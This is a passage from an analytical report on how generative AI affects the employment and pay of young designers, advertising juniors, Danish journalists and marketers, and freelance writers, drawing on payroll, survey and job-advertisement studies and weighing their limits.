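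### Young designers and agency juniors

Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, but neither Makridis nor Politano reports separate results for this group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines beginners using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The latest version, from August 2026, covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026.

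The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind in this way.

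Graphic designers, art directors and producers belong to the second most exposed group. The 19% figure therefore covers young designers together with young accountants, programmers and customer service staff, and designers may have done better or worse than the average. Writers, reporters and illustrators do not appear among the 50 largest occupations that the paper lists for each group.

Employers hired fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. A trained designer who never found a first job would not appear in layoff counts, and her absence would not lower designers' average pay.

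Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly use it to learn or improve their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Makridis found that artists mostly use AI for ideas and other early stages of their work, which would put many of them in the second group. But a survey of working artists can't show how their clients use the same tools.

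Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not an estimate of AI's effect. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations already differed around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only about 9 points once the researchers accounted for each occupation's share of college graduates. The smaller figure could plausibly be due to chance. A general weakness in demand for new graduates may therefore explain some of the decline, though AI could be one reason for that weakness.

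The ADP sample also contains few media companies. The information sector, which includes publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications, accounts for only 3.4% of the observations. Very small firms, such as a design studio with five employees, are rare too.

British advertising agencies have also cut back on young staff. The share of staff aged 25 and under at agencies in the IPA, the main trade body, has fallen from 17.4% to 11.8% in three years. Creative Boom reports these figures in an article on the 2026 AI report from D&AD, a British organisation that gives awards for advertising and design.

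The same article reports that people aged 20 to 24 held 6.5% of American advertising and public relations jobs in 2024, down from 10.5% in 2019. That was the lowest share since 2020, so the share was apparently about as low during the pandemic. AI can't have caused that earlier dip, which came before ChatGPT. More than half of agencies have slowed or paused entry-level hiring, which is consistent with the payroll data.

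D&AD (2026) consulted 197 founders, creative directors, producers and other industry leaders. Its report was sponsored by Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that licenses stock images. According to Foley (2026), in *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, the main finding is that the industry is cutting things that AI can't replace. Junior jobs are an example. An agency that uses AI for first drafts instead of hiring a beginner loses the experienced art director that the beginner would have become in ten years. The leaders know their own agencies well, but the views of 197 people whom D&AD chose to consult can't show how many jobs the industry has cut or how many of those cuts AI caused.

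### Job advertisements for designers

Experienced people could still have plenty of work even as the share of young staff falls. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (June 2026) reports that US job advertisements for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing creative work instead of replacing creative workers.

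Adobe sells AI image tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The rise is also weak evidence because Adobe changed its data source between September and April. It took the September advertisements from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policies, and Adobe used a collection from the data company Revelio Labs for April.

The two collections may not cover the same employers or classify jobs the same way. If a town had 1,000 vacancies for designers in both months, and the first collection included 50% of them and the second 54%, the count would rise by 8% even though the number of vacancies hadn't changed. Employers may also advertise more in some months than in others, and two counts seven months apart aren't enough to tell whether a rise is seasonal or lasting.

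The figures on skills are more informative but have the same problem. The share of creative job advertisements that listed AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. In April it was 18% among medium-sized and large companies and 8% among small businesses and people working alone. Of the advertisements that listed AI skills, 11% were for graphic designers and 10% for video editors. The other 85% of creative job advertisements did not mention AI, although an employer can expect a skill without listing it.

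Adobe also interviewed and surveyed people who do the work. Several said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now generate their own, while demand for important advertisements had held up. Some clients allow AI in early sketches but not in the finished advertisement. This restriction would protect the designer who makes the final version, but the junior who used to draw the sketches might still lose work.

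Pay also depends on how many people want the jobs. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training for creative work, roughly three times the number of current creative professionals and students combined. Three quarters of them consider generative AI very or extremely important to that plan. The estimate comes from an online survey and probably includes many people who will never apply for a job. But if 5% of them did, 600,000 people would be competing for vacancies whose number grew by 8% at most. As with the newcomers in the illustrators' example, tools that make creative work easier to enter can lower pay even if demand for the work rises.

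### Journalists and marketers in Denmark

The American figures on jobs and pay don't show which workers or companies use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides this information for Denmark, using survey answers that the national statistics office could link to official records of each person's pay and hours. About 25,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI answered the latest survey in late 2024. The occupations included journalists and marketing professionals, but not designers or illustrators.

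Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare people who used chatbots at work with similar people who did not. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the two groups' earnings and hours had changed by similar amounts. The estimates ruled out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result also held for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour on each day they used chatbots.

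| What chatbot users reported | Journalists | Marketing professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Any time saved | 67% | 90% |
| Better quality | 39% | 70% |
| More creativity | 47% | 63% |
| Working hours saved, on average | 2.5% | 6.1% |

A time saving of 2.5% is one hour for a journalist who works 40 hours a week. That is far below the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment, which used short writing tasks, but reporters spend most of their week on other things. Among the journalists who saved time, 85% spent at least some of it on other tasks, and about 5% took more breaks. At least 98% of the journalists who used chatbots said the tools had not affected their earnings.

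Saving one hour a week gives an employer little reason to change anyone's salary, which likely explains these answers. Rigid pay scales don't explain them, because Danish journalists' collective agreements leave at least part of their pay to workplace negotiation.

The evidence on journalists is weaker than the study's size suggests. Only 325 of the 2024 respondents were journalists according to official records. The paper reports no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, but its charts of results by occupation leave out journalists. With so few journalists, a separate estimate could have missed a change of several per cent.

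Employment of journalists aged 22 to 25 has also declined in Denmark since October 2022, when official records showed 532 of them among about 9,600 journalists. Employment of young marketers and programmers has declined too. But across the 11 occupations, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of young staff any more than other workplaces did. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies buy AI tools and then stop hiring beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers are hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later.

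The researchers' method can't detect harm that falls equally on chatbot users and non-users. If Google's AI answers reduce every newspaper's traffic, journalists suffer whether or not they use chatbots, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the harm. The researchers argue that these wider effects must be small, partly because almost all non-users reported no change in their earnings. That is reasonable for 2024, but AI search has since had much more time to affect newspapers' budgets. The pay records also cover only employees, so they can't show whether a newspaper stopped ordering articles from freelancers.

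### Why platform losses barely show in national figures

Posts for writing jobs on freelance platforms fell by 24% to 30% relative to other work within nine months of ChatGPT's release. No drop that large appears in national pay data, mainly because platforms handle a small share of paid writing. The invented example below assumes that share is 5%.

Suppose 100 writers each earn $50,000 a year, and $250,000 of their combined $5 million comes from platforms. If their platform income falls by 30%, they lose $75,000 in total, or 1.5% of their combined income. A national survey with a margin of error of several per cent would not detect that drop.

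The loss can still hurt those affected. If ten of the 100 writers earn half their income on platforms and the other 90 earn nothing there, each of the ten loses $7,500, or 15% of her income. All ten would still describe themselves as writers in a government survey, so its count of writers would not change.

Official figures for writers leave out much platform work. Household surveys usually classify people by their main job, so a teacher who writes blog posts in the evening counts as a teacher. Such side work seems to be common, since the average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' study earned only about $200 a month on Upwork. Many freelancers also live in a different country from their clients. If an American company stops ordering articles from a writer in Bangladesh, the lost work appears in the platform's data but not in US labour statistics.

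Headline figures from platforms can also make losses sound larger than they were. Teutloff and colleagues, for example, reported a relative fall of 24%, but the actual fall was about 11%, and at most the smaller figure would appear in national statistics on employment and pay.

Companies also drop freelancers faster than employees. A client can stop ordering blog posts the day it subscribes to ChatGPT, while an employer that wants fewer copywriters often waits for people to leave. If ten of an agency's 100 copywriters leave in a year and it replaces only five, its copywriting staff shrinks by 5% without dismissals. In the first year or two, the change would therefore be easier to see in hiring than in total employment. American payroll data show it in hiring, among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

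Some of the difference may be real and lasting. Platform clients buy many short, standard pieces that a chatbot can write from a brief instruction, while an employed writer also attends meetings, knows the company and takes responsibility for mistakes. A 30% fall in posts for blog articles does not mean that salaried writers will eventually lose 30% of their jobs.

AI's effect is hardest to measure for self-employed writers and illustrators who find their own clients. They do much the same work as platform freelancers, and nearly two thirds of American writers are self-employed. Makridis's data include them but end in 2024, and Politano's industry figures, which run to 2026, probably leave them out. Neither source can show whether this group's incomes fell in 2025 and 2026, when clients could use much better models instead of hiring them.
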